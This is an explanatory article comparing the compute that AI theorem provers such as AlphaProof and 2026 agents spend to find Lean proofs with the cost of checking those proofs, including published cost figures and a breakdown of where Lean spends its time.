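# The Cost of Finding and Checking Proofs in AI Theorem Provers

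## What is being compared when finding a proof is set against checking it?

An AI theorem prover is a program, usually built around a language model, that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. A proof assistant is software that checks those proofs. Finding a hard proof can take hundreds of chip-days on specialised hardware, while the check runs on an ordinary processor. The size of this difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on an AI's work, because a check that takes little computation would let them reject work that lacks a valid proof. Many recent provers write proofs in Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. A very small Lean theorem is enough to show what finding and checking each involve.

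### One theorem, from script to kernel

Suppose *a* is true and *b* is true. Then "*a* and *b* and *a*" is true as well. Here is that statement in Lean with a proof, adapted from Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```lean
theorem small (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb ha
```

The top line is the statement. `Prop` is the type of propositions, `ha` and `hb` are names for the assumptions that `a` and `b` hold, and `∧` means "and". The script after `by` consists of two tactics, which are commands for building parts of a proof in the proof assistant. `And.intro` is the rule that takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of both. Applying it to `ha` proves the left half of the goal and leaves `b ∧ a` to prove. The `exact` line supplies a proof of `b ∧ a`, which completes the proof.

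The script is only a set of instructions. Lean carries them out during elaboration, the stage in which it runs tactics, fills in omitted details and produces a complete proof term. The proof term is the fully explicit proof object, and for this theorem it looks roughly like this:

```lean
fun (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) =>
  @And.intro a (b ∧ a) ha (@And.intro b a hb ha)
```

Elaboration determines that the outer `And.intro` joins `a` to `b ∧ a`, a detail that isn't in the script. A longer script that takes the same steps one at a time produces the same term.

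The kernel, a small trusted program, then decides whether the proof term is valid. It treats the theorem as a type and checks that the proof is a value of that type. In the inner `And.intro`, `hb` is a proof of `b` and `ha` is a proof of `a`, so the result has type `b ∧ a`. The outer `And.intro` joins `ha` to that result, which gives `a ∧ (b ∧ a)`. This matches the type in the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a faulty tactic had swapped `hb` and `ha` inside the term, the types would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this is why nobody needs to trust the tactics. However elaborate they are, they have to produce a term that the kernel can check.

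The kernel stays small partly because the elaborator does so much beforehand. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel performs no unification (solving for the blanks that a proof script leaves open) because the elaborator has already done it. How the time divides between the two stages has to be measured. Skipping the kernel to save time is risky. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a prover that sent its tactics to Lean through an interface whose early version did not run the kernel on what each tactic produced. The prover found 12 incorrect proofs of competition problems, which the interface accepted as correct.

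A user who doesn't want to rely on Lean's own program can produce an export file, a text file containing every definition and proof term in a development. An independent checker, which is a separately written kernel, reads the file, infers the type of each proof term, and compares it with the stated theorem. It can also print the statements for a person to read. "Checking the proof" can therefore mean running the script through elaboration and the kernel, running the kernel alone on a finished term, or rechecking an export file along with everything the theorem depends on. Each takes a different amount of computation, so a figure for checking means little unless its author says which stages it includes.

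### Why finding should cost more

The textbook argument for expecting a gap between finding and checking assumes a much simpler checker than Lean's. Let a proof be a string of *n* symbols in which every line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The checker confirms each line, so its time grows in proportion to *n*, or to some low power of *n* if it has to search for the earlier lines. An unguided search for a proof has to try strings, and with *k* symbols there are *kⁿ* strings of length *n*, so its time grows exponentially.

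The same comparison holds for tactics, on a more realistic scale. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, samples six tactics at a time, according to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. With six options at every step, there are about 60 million possible ten-step scripts and about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible twenty-step scripts. Doubling a script's length therefore doubles the work of checking it but squares the number of scripts a blind search might have to try.

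That argument assumes that the search is blind. The logician Gödel (1956) asked in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* how fast φ(*n*) grows, where φ(*n*) is the number of steps that the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of *n* symbols. His only lower bound was linear. He thought it quite possible that φ(*n*) grows no faster than *n* or *n*², which would reduce the work of trying *N* candidates to something like log *N* or its square. A polynomial-time method for this problem exists if and only if P = NP. The counting argument therefore gives the work needed for blind search, and an AI prover is supposed to do better. Hubert and colleagues report that the fully trained AlphaProof solves about 30% of historical problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations, or steps of tree search, and that earlier versions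 could not match this with vastly more. For such systems, the gap between finding and checking has to be measured because it cannot be calculated from *kⁿ*.

A check is short relative to the proof, but a short provable statement may have no short proof. As *nonasymptotic complexity results* (2011) explains, in a consistent system with a computable list of axioms and a little arithmetic, no computable function *f* can guarantee that every provable statement of size *n* has a proof of size at most *f*(*n*). If one did, a machine could decide whether any statement is provable by inspecting all proofs up to that size, but no machine can decide this. The post *length of proofs* on a logic mailing list gives finite forms of Kruskal's theorem, a result about trees, as examples of short theorems whose proofs are all extremely long.

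Proof length also depends on the proof system. Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* recounts a theorem that Gödel stated in 1936: moving from one level of higher-order arithmetic to the next shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Without that shortening, these proofs can take a great deal of computation to check. Their length does not by itself close the gap between finding and checking, since a searcher has to produce the long proof as well.

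Computation inside the kernel is the more direct threat to the ratio. Lean accepts a proof of `2 + 3 = 5` that amounts to "both sides are the same", because the kernel can work out the sum. If an enormous calculation replaced the sum, the proof would be just as short but would take much longer to check.

### Two costs and a ratio

Search compute is all the computation that goes into looking for a proof, including the failed attempts. It leaves out the training of the model unless a figure states otherwise. Checking cost is the computation needed to accept or reject one finished proof, with the stages always named. The cost ratio divides one by the other for the same proof:

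cost ratio = search compute ÷ checking cost

Many provers run Lean constantly while they search, and all of those runs belong to search compute. *Compile to Compress* (2026), for instance, describes a prover that compiles every proof it samples, with a budget of 256 samples per problem on one benchmark. A problem that uses up the budget costs 256 compilations, of which at most one is the check of the proof that somebody finally uses. (Compilation was negligible there beside the cost of running the model.)

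It is hard to put numbers into the formula because almost every research group counts something different. Google reports TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of its AI chips in use for a day. Others report GPU-hours, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), dollars, or attempts. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compares provers that sample 32 or 64 complete proofs per problem with a tree-search prover whose budget is 4 × 32 × 600 expansions, each of which only extends the search from one point. The paper lists both kinds of budget in the same column, although one can't be converted into the other.

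Even tokens do not convert into money at a steady rate. In *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished proofs from real Lean projects, Gemini Flash 3 wrote 643 million output tokens at an estimated total cost of $1,989, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 17 million for $1,101. Gemini produced 38 times the output for less than twice the money, on a similar amount of input. Caching complicates the conversion further. A model can reread its earlier context quickly from a cache, so *ProofCoder* (2026) budgets 200,000 non-cached tokens per attempt and sets a separate ceiling of 5 million tokens in all. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that its cached tokens took little time but were still billed, so a run can be expensive even if it finishes quickly.

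The most common confusion about checking is between wall-clock time and processor time. A check that runs on eight threads and finishes in an hour takes one hour of wall-clock time and eight thread-hours. A thread-hour is one processor thread occupied for one hour. Because a thread may sit idle for part of that hour, the number of thread-hours is an upper bound on processor time.

### What goes into the total

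Leaving out failed attempts probably distorts comparisons more than differences in units do. *MerLean-Prover* averaged $118.35 and just under two hours per problem on one benchmark, but that average covers only the ten problems it solved. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written verified code, shows how much such an average can hide. With the model Kimi, successful attempts used 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens each, while failed attempts ran until time was up and used 17 to 20 million. Between 15% and 27% of the runs failed. If a fifth of runs fail at 18 million tokens each and the rest succeed at 1 million, failures account for about four-fifths of all tokens used, and the total comes to 5.5 million tokens per success.

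Hubert and colleagues count failures. Their "compute per problem" is the total for the evaluation divided by the number of problems, solved or not, so it is lower than the compute per proof when some problems go unsolved. At 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 72.6% of the algebra problems in a set of past IMO problems and 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. If the compute was spread evenly over subjects, each algebra proof took about 690 TPU-days and each combinatorics proof about 2,460. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives a light AlphaProof search as 0.05 TPU-hours for one attempt and 0.5 for all ten, and a ratio of finding to checking could use either number.

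Training is different because there is no natural way to divide its compute among proofs. AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, which is 328 TPU-days per problem if divided among the 244 problems of one test set, or about two TPU-hours per proof if divided among a million future proofs. Comparisons also depend on which stages of training are counted. When Kripner and Straka compared their own small prover with AlphaProof, they found that AlphaProof had used 63,000 times as much compute in total, 42,000 times as much without the stage that translated problems into Lean, and 17,000 times as much if only the main training counted.

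To make that comparison, Kripner and Straka converted hardware time into floating-point operations using nominal chip speeds, and guessed where a developer had disclosed nothing. This method is reasonable for comparing provers with one another but close to useless for comparing search with checking, because a kernel matches and rewrites symbols and does hardly any floating-point arithmetic. They treated the two processor nodes used in their training as negligible and left them out of the total.

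Comparing raw hours misleads in the opposite direction, by making checking look more expensive than it is. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports 23,040 GPU-hours for the model that generated its training data and 76,800 processor core-hours for the Lean service that ran beside it. The second figure is more than three times the first, but an H200 GPU costs far more than a processor core, and the core-hours cover checks made throughout the work, not only checks of finished proofs. Both figures also measure allocated time, including time when the hardware was idle. Money would be the fairest common unit, but the estimate of $122,000 to $146,000 in *daVinci-Prover* covers the GPUs and omits the Lean service. *AIProver* (2026) also prices reserved GPUs, at a flat $0.32 per attempt regardless of how heavily they were used.

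### The gate

A gate is a rule that allows an AI's output to be released only after a checker has accepted an accompanying proof. The output might be a program, with a proof that it meets its specification.

The cost ratio determines how much such a rule adds to the cost of finding a proof. At a ratio of 1,000, checking adds 0.1%; at a ratio of 1, it doubles the total. Rejected submissions have to be checked too, so if nine out of ten proofs are rejected, each release requires ten checks. A high ratio mainly benefits whoever does the checking, since the producer still has to pay for the search, which may cost more than the output is worth.

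A gate also needs a stricter check than a mathematician working alone. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and for both it recommends a dedicated tool, `comparator`, over the editor's check marks. The guide also warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended. A person has to read the specification to check that, and neither side of the ratio includes this work.

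## How much computation do AI provers spend to find a proof?

AlphaProof's published compute budgets range from two minutes to 500 days per problem on one of Google's AI chips, a factor of 360,000. The computation needed to find a proof depends heavily on the proof. It also depends on how the prover searches, because the main methods use computation for different things.

### What a search spends computation on

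A tree search builds a proof one tactic at a time. A neural network takes the current goal and proposes a few tactics. Lean runs them, and each tactic that works leads to a new position with its own remaining goals. The network also estimates how promising each position is, and the program uses those estimates to choose where to continue. Every step requires running both the network and Lean, and most steps are on branches that don't end up in the finished proof. AlphaProof searches this way with a network of 3 billion parameters, which is small compared with current language models.

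Sampling whole proofs is simpler. A language model writes a complete script and Lean compiles it. If the script fails, the program discards it and starts again. Nearly all the computation goes into generating text, including any reasoning that comes before the proof. The attempts are independent, so they are easy to spread over many machines, but none of them uses information from earlier failures.

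For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the target theorem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. It generates millions of variants, searches for proofs of them, and updates its network on the results. The computation for all three steps counts as search compute, even though this is training, because it serves a single theorem.

Most of the strongest provers of 2026 are agents, general-purpose language models that work in a loop. The model edits a Lean file, Lean compiles it, and the model uses the error messages to make its next edit. Many agents also split a theorem into lemmas and put `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts provisionally, where a proof is missing. An agent uses computation to generate text, to reread its earlier work at every turn, and to run Lean after almost every edit.

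### AlphaProof's budgets

AlphaProof is the best-documented case. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. The method appeared in *Nature* only in November 2025, so the figures describe a prover now more than two years old. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the share of problems solved at four compute budgets per problem. The two smaller budgets cover tree search alone, while the two larger ones include training on variants of the problem. The Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates.

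| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
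| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

In the Putnam geometry row, the solve rate oddly falls when the budget rises a hundredfold. The 39.5% in that row matches the number theory figure at the same budget, so it could be a copying error. It could also be noise if the geometry set is small.

The return on extra compute falls steeply. On IMO algebra, a budget of two TPU-minutes per problem uses about 4.5 TPU-minutes for each problem solved. Raising the budget to 12 TPU-hours increases the share of problems solved by 8.3 percentage points, or about 6 TPU-days per additional problem solved. Each further problem takes about 330 TPU-days when the budget rises to 50 TPU-days, and about 9,600 TPU-days when it rises to 500. A problem in this last group takes roughly three million times as much compute as one in the first.

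On IMO algebra, tree search raised the solve rate by about 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the move to training on variants raised it by about 7. This suggests that training was the better use of compute, at least for algebra, but the table has no 50-TPU-day run of tree search alone for comparison. In number theory, tree search gained more, at about 9 points per tenfold increase, compared with 4.5 for the move to training on variants. Combinatorics improved little with either method, and its solve rate less than doubled over the full 360,000-fold range of compute.

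In *Formal Conjectures*, a slightly updated AlphaProof used 0.8 TPU-hours for 16,000 simulations, or about 0.18 seconds of chip time per simulation. At that rate, a budget of 12 TPU-hours would allow about 240,000 simulations, and two TPU-minutes would allow fewer than 700. More than half of the IMO algebra problems fall within the 12-hour budget, so an average dominated by 500-day runs would greatly overstate the search compute for a typical proof.

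These budgets leave out the work of generating candidate answers before the proof search at the 2024 IMO. Four of the six problems asked for an answer, for example "find all functions", so AlphaProof needed a candidate answer to prove. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidates. The proofs then took days of computation.

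### AlphaProof's training

AlphaProof's main training phase took 80,000 TPU-days. At its highest setting, 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof would use that much compute on just 160 problems, so evaluating it on a larger set can take more compute than the main training phase did. Before that phase, the network was pre-trained for 3 million steps on a dataset of 300 billion tokens, then briefly trained on 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

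During training, AlphaProof directed more computation to problems it had failed to prove, according to the settings in the supplement. A problem started with 250 simulations and received 17% more after each failure, reaching the ceiling of 16,000 after 27 failures. Once AlphaProof could prove a problem reliably, its weight in the selection dropped to a thousandth of the weight given to problems at the edge of its ability. Half of the attempts tried to disprove the statement, which makes sense because a machine had translated millions of problems into Lean and some of the translations were false. In training on variants, the budget started at 125 simulations and doubled after each failure.

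### Counting attempts

Provers that sample whole proofs usually report pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts passes Lean's check. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the expected number of attempts up to the first success is 1/*p*. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries has a 0.3% chance of falling within 32 attempts and a 56% chance within 8,192. Large sampling budgets mainly buy proofs of this kind, at thousands of attempts each.

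DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model with 671 billion parameters, was tested on miniF2F, a benchmark of 244 competition-style problems. It solved 82.4% of them within 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% within 8,192. Raising the limit 256-fold therefore gained about 16 problems. The roughly 27 problems it never solved took about 221,000 attempts in total. Kimina-Prover Preview, with 72 billion parameters, solved 80.7% of the same benchmark with 8,192 attempts per problem.

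Goedel-Prover-V2, released later in 2025, needed far fewer attempts. Its 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1% of the miniF2F benchmark within 32 attempts, and 90.4% when it used Lean's error messages to correct its proofs. On PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems written in Lean, it solved 86 problems with up to 184 attempts each. Better training had replaced most of the sampling, but the attempt counts alone don't show how much compute that saved.

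Even the number of attempts is not a meaningful measure of compute for the more elaborate systems of 2025. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, for example, stores proved lemmas and revises its proofs over many rounds. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). ByteDance reported that this took less than nine hours, but calculating the compute would also require the number of chips. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a search for Lean proofs, a language model that proposes lemmas in ordinary mathematical prose, and a separate geometry solver. It reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO problems and has since formalized solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* compares these agents by what they solved and does not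 list compute alongside the results.

By 2026 a single attempt at a proof could use a very large amount of computation. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, point out that one attempt by the system Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one attempt by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. The papers on both systems report their results as pass@1. The longest successful attempts by h1 itself, an agent built at Meta, took as many as 1,123 rounds or 95 hours, and also count as pass@1.

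### What the agents of 2026 cost

Moalla and colleagues therefore measure cost in dollars, multiplying the number of tokens a run used by the model's public prices. Their average cost per problem normally includes the problems that h1 failed to solve. During a run, when the model submits a proof, a validator compares the result with the original statement. If the validator rejects it, the program summarizes the work so far and the model continues from that summary.

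Competition problems have become cheap to prove this way. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, h1 solved 598 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench at an estimated $1.08 per problem. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 in a single run per problem and the last two after further attempts, at an average of $17.86 per problem, including failures. Aleph Prover had also solved all 672, at about $74 per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO for about $8 each.

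Proofs of harder mathematics cost more to find, though still not much by the standards of research. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 algebra problems in FATE-X, which are at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, at $38 per problem. It also solved 14 of 23 theorems of similar difficulty from another benchmark, at $26.38 per solved theorem.

The price of a given result also falls quickly as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a cap of $25 per problem to solve 66 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed less than $9 for the same number. Any dollar figure for search therefore goes out of date quickly, and the ratio of search cost to checking cost for a theorem can fall severalfold within a year while the checking cost stays the same.

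Two programs that run the same model can differ just as much. On a sample of 100 problems, AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69, both using Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 makes small edits and rereads its earlier work from a cache, where a token can cost a hundredth as much as a newly written one.

More reasoning can also reduce costs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the 100 problems at $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each and needed far fewer compilations. With GPT-5.2, h1 proved problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam for $81.52, whereas another system, Numina, had a $1,000 budget and a special workflow for that problem.

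Search compute therefore depends on both the prover and the theorem. A high ratio of search compute to checking compute can mean that the theorem is hard to prove and easy to check, or only that the prover was inefficient.

### The search through 353 Erdős problems

Failed searches matter far more for open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open Erdős problems stated in Lean. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise partial proofs, and other models rank them. The system starts new attempts from the best ones and uses AlphaProof to try to fill in missing pieces. A search stopped when it found a proof or reached 3,000 episodes, each an extended session of reasoning and editing by the model.

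Nexus solved nine of the 353 problems, at what Tsoukalas and colleagues describe as a few hundred dollars per problem. They caution that the reported costs leave out much of the cost of discovery, because the system ran on all 353 problems and finding out which were tractable took a great deal of computation. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per proof. The true figure may well be higher, since failed searches ran to the limit while successful ones stopped early.

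AlphaProof's share was about 27.5 TPU-hours, or $60, per problem. This covers its use as a tool inside the larger system. Running alone as a tree search, AlphaProof solved none of the nine Erdős problems, so $60 is not its cost of proving one. The figures imply a price of about $2.18 per TPU-hour. At that rate, AlphaProof's 12-TPU-hour budget comes to $26 and its 500-TPU-day budget to about $26,000, assuming that the chips are comparable.

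Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a much simpler agent, which only alternates between Gemini and the Lean compiler, on the nine solved problems, and it solved them all. On the six problems with plotted costs, the simpler agent cost two to five times as much as the full system for two hard problems and about half as much for the other four. But this comparison includes only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show which design would have found more proofs among the other 344.

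The same selection affects later comparisons. On five of these problems, a single h1 attempt with the same Gemini model succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full Nexus system. When Moalla and colleagues include the cost of failed attempts, their average rises only from $121 to $138. The increase is small because all five problems were already known to be within reach.

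*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this by choosing its problems in advance. It selected 68 open Erdős problems for interest and difficulty, gave each of five AI models $300 per problem, and required a formally verified solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Astra's expected cost per solution was therefore about $10,000, which is in the same range as the rough estimate for Nexus and about 30 times the price of a single attempt. A larger budget would probably have found more solutions, since some of those from additional attempts cost more than $300 and two problems were solved in only one of three attempts.

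Easier open problems are far cheaper to resolve. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains many minor conjectures, and Nexus proved 44 of the 492 it tried. *OEIS Open* (2026) cites correspondence in which Nexus's developers put the cost at roughly $10 per resolved conjecture, and about $50 for the hardest few. Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved 30% of the same set with a cap of $50 per conjecture, so its total cost, including failed attempts, was at most about $167 per resolved conjecture.

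### Finding the idea and writing it in Lean

Formally proving an open problem involves both finding an argument and translating it into Lean, and most cost figures combine the two. The translation can take more work. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, an OpenAI model resolved an Erdős conjecture about unit distances with an 18-page prose proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that had to be formalized first.

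More typical translations cost hundreds of dollars. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a team of agents that turns existing arguments for Erdős problems into Lean. Three runs cost $189, $257 and $624 at GPT-5.5 prices and launched between 33 and 111 worker agents. They took from about 11.5 to nearly 41 hours, excluding waits for automated builds. In the $257 run, the agents spent part of their effort repairing the plan, which included an estimate that was false as written. Translation often involves this kind of repair, so it can't be cleanly separated from finding a proof.

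If the search compute for a theorem covers only the prose argument, it leaves out the compute used to produce the formal proof that Lean checks, so the ratio of search compute to checking compute is too low.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model, in the largest release so far. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result used compute equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

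OpenAI's three-hour average refers to an amount of computation, measured in units of a commercial product whose hardware use is not public. An essay on the mathematics site Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), misreads it as the time the models worked on each result. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert it to somewhere between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, and stress that this estimate is very rough. OpenAI states that its theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computation than the average.

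The main gap is again the lack of data on compute spent on failed attempts. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it produced results on about 9% of them. If a failed attempt used as much compute as a successful one, the total, including failures, is about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per problem with a result, or between $1,100 and $11,000 using the conversion by Leech and colleagues. The upper end is close to the figure from *FrontierMath Erdős*.

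Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems in the release, or about 156. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. OpenAI acknowledged in its notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean proofs could have issues. The remaining 216 problems had no complete formal proof to check, so they have a search cost but no cost ratio, and a gate requiring such a proof would have held them all back.

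### What each figure leaves out

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, which *FrontierMath Erdős* summarizes, that announcements of AI mathematics often omit the number of attempts and the compute. For example, OpenAI said that each proof in its earlier set of ten, from August 2026, cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

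Nearly all of these figures somewhat understate the search compute, because token prices and counts of TPU-days exclude the processors that run Lean.

| Source | Published figure | Does it include failures? | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubert and colleagues | 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days per problem | Yes | Main training; generation of candidate answers; processors running Lean |
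| Moalla and colleagues | About $1 to $38 per problem on benchmarks | Yes, in most averages | Processors running Lean; training of the models |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | A few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem | No | 344 unsuccessful searches |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | About $10,000 per solution | Yes | The split between discovery and writing Lean |
| *OEIS Open*, quoting the Nexus developers | About $10 per resolved conjecture | Unclear | The method of calculation |
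| *LeanMarathon* | $189 to $624 per run | Not applicable | Discovery of the original argument; automated Lean builds |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | No | About 3,600 problems without a result; hardware and tokens; the share spent on Lean code |
| Willison, on OpenAI's ten proofs | Less than $2,000 per proof | No | The number of problems attempted |

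## Which part of checking a Lean proof takes the time?

Elaboration takes most of the time. When Lean builds Mathlib from source, the kernel does roughly a twentieth of the work. The largest part is searching for facts that the proof scripts leave out, so checking a script also involves a good deal of finding.

### One file through the stages

A short file is enough to show what each stage does:

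```lean
import Mathlib

theorem add_nothing (x : ℝ) : x + 0 = x := by
  simp
```

The first line loads Mathlib. Lean keeps a compiled copy of each library file, containing definitions and proofs that the kernel has already accepted, and maps these copies into memory. This took 1.5 seconds for the whole library, according to *Are We Fast Yet*, a 2024 set of slides by Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers. Lean also has to assemble tables of simplification rules, notation and other data for the later stages. Gerbscheid (2026) found that redundant entries in one minor table accounted for 0.39% of the instructions executed in a Mathlib build.

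Parsing turns the text into a syntax tree, which takes almost no time.

Elaboration starts with the statement. The symbol `+` can mean addition of numbers, matrices or functions, so Lean has to find the addition for the real numbers. It does this by type-class search, also called type-class inference. A type class is a kind of structure, such as a ring or a normed field, and an instance is a recorded fact that some type has that structure. Many instances are conditional. For example, every field is a ring, and every ring has an addition. Lean works backwards through these rules from the structure it needs until it reaches something already known about the real numbers, and backtracks when a route fails.

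Lean then runs the `simp` tactic, a simplifier that rewrites the goal using equations marked in the library for this purpose. Here it finds the rule that *a* + 0 = *a* in any structure with a suitable zero. Before applying the rule, Lean has to establish that the real numbers are such a structure, which requires another type-class search. The goal becomes `x = x`, which `simp` closes. The resulting proof term names the rule and every instance explicitly.

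The kernel then checks this term without having to choose rules or find instances. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) explains that Lean can run proofs, kernel checks and linting (automatic style checks) in parallel, so the kernel check doesn't have to delay the rest of the file. Lean also compiles executable definitions.

### Why the same step can be slow in one stage and fast in the next

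In the example, the rule about *a* + 0 refers to the addition of an abstract structure, while the theorem refers to the addition of real numbers. The kernel has to check that these different expressions are definitionally equal, which means that unfolding definitions and carrying out computations makes them identical. Definitional equality also includes a few extra rules, such as one that treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

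Lean defines addition of natural numbers by recursion on the second number, so `n + 0` computes to `n`. This makes the two definitionally equal. The expression `0 + n` also equals `n`, but it does not compute to `n` when `n` is unknown, so the equality needs a proof by induction.

The elaborator makes these comparisons too, and many more of them than the kernel does. Each time it tries a rule or an instance, it has to check whether the candidate fits. Mathlib often has several routes from one structure to another, such as two ways of deriving addition from a normed field. Lean has to confirm that the results agree, which a mathematician would never think to check. Unlike the kernel, the elaborator may also have to fill in blanks to make two expressions match.

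*What is the elaborator doing in this example* (Hughes, 2023) describes a proof that took the elaborator three seconds but that the kernel accepted instantly. The theorem is that removing the duplicates from a list of nine zeros leaves a list with one zero. The proof amounts to "both sides are the same", and Hughes wrote out every detail, so the elaborator apparently had nothing left to fill in. Each additional zero roughly tripled the elaborator's time. At that rate, a list of 15 zeros would have taken more than half an hour.

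This kind of growth suggests that the elaborator was repeating the same comparisons at every level. A pending change to Lean made the example about 2.5 times faster but did not change the growth rate. Ullrich said in the discussion that the elaborator's more complex code makes it harder to store results for reuse, but that there is no fundamental reason for the difference. Writing the proof as `by rfl`, which invokes a tactic for the same kind of equality, instead of `rfl` avoided the slow path.

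The kernel can also be the slower stage. Its running time depends mainly on how many definitions it has to unfold, according to lean-bench's documentation page *Compiled code is not the only way Lean evaluates*. When a tactic finds an answer with fast compiled code, the kernel may still have to repeat the calculation by unfolding definitions. A proof's size is therefore a poor predictor of its kernel time. The official kernel takes 35.5 seconds to check one 1.2 MB test file on Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares checkers for Lean proofs. That is more than half the time it needs for a 332 MB file of Lean's basic library.

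### The profile of Mathlib

The best-known breakdown of Lean's time is a chart in Ullrich's 2024 slides, which shows type-class inference taking 45% of a Mathlib build and the kernel taking 4%. The chart had already appeared in 2023 slides by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, and the latest change to Lean marked on it dates from July 2023. Another slide in the 2024 set, which compares Lean 4 with the previous version, lists type-class inference at 1 hour 46 minutes of about five hours on a single core, or about 35%. The 45% figure was therefore probably out of date by the time of the 2024 slides.

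In April 2024, *Ways to speed up Mathlib* (Stoll, 2024) gave a more detailed profile by adding up the times Lean's profiler recorded during a complete build. The right-hand column below combines its finer categories to match the chart.

| Work | Ullrich's chart (2023) | Stoll (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Type-class inference | 45% | 36.6% |
| Simplifier | 11% | 16.1% |
| Other tactics | 16% | 9.5% |
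| Interpretation and other elaboration | 13% | 19.5% |
| Import and compilation | 5% | 11.2% |
| Kernel | 4% | 4.7% |
| Parsing | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | About 6%, unlabelled | 2.2% |

"Interpretation" is the time Lean spends running code that it has not compiled to machine code, including many of Mathlib's tactics. If a tactic starts a type-class search, the search time counts towards type-class inference, so the table shows less time for tactics than a user spends waiting for them.

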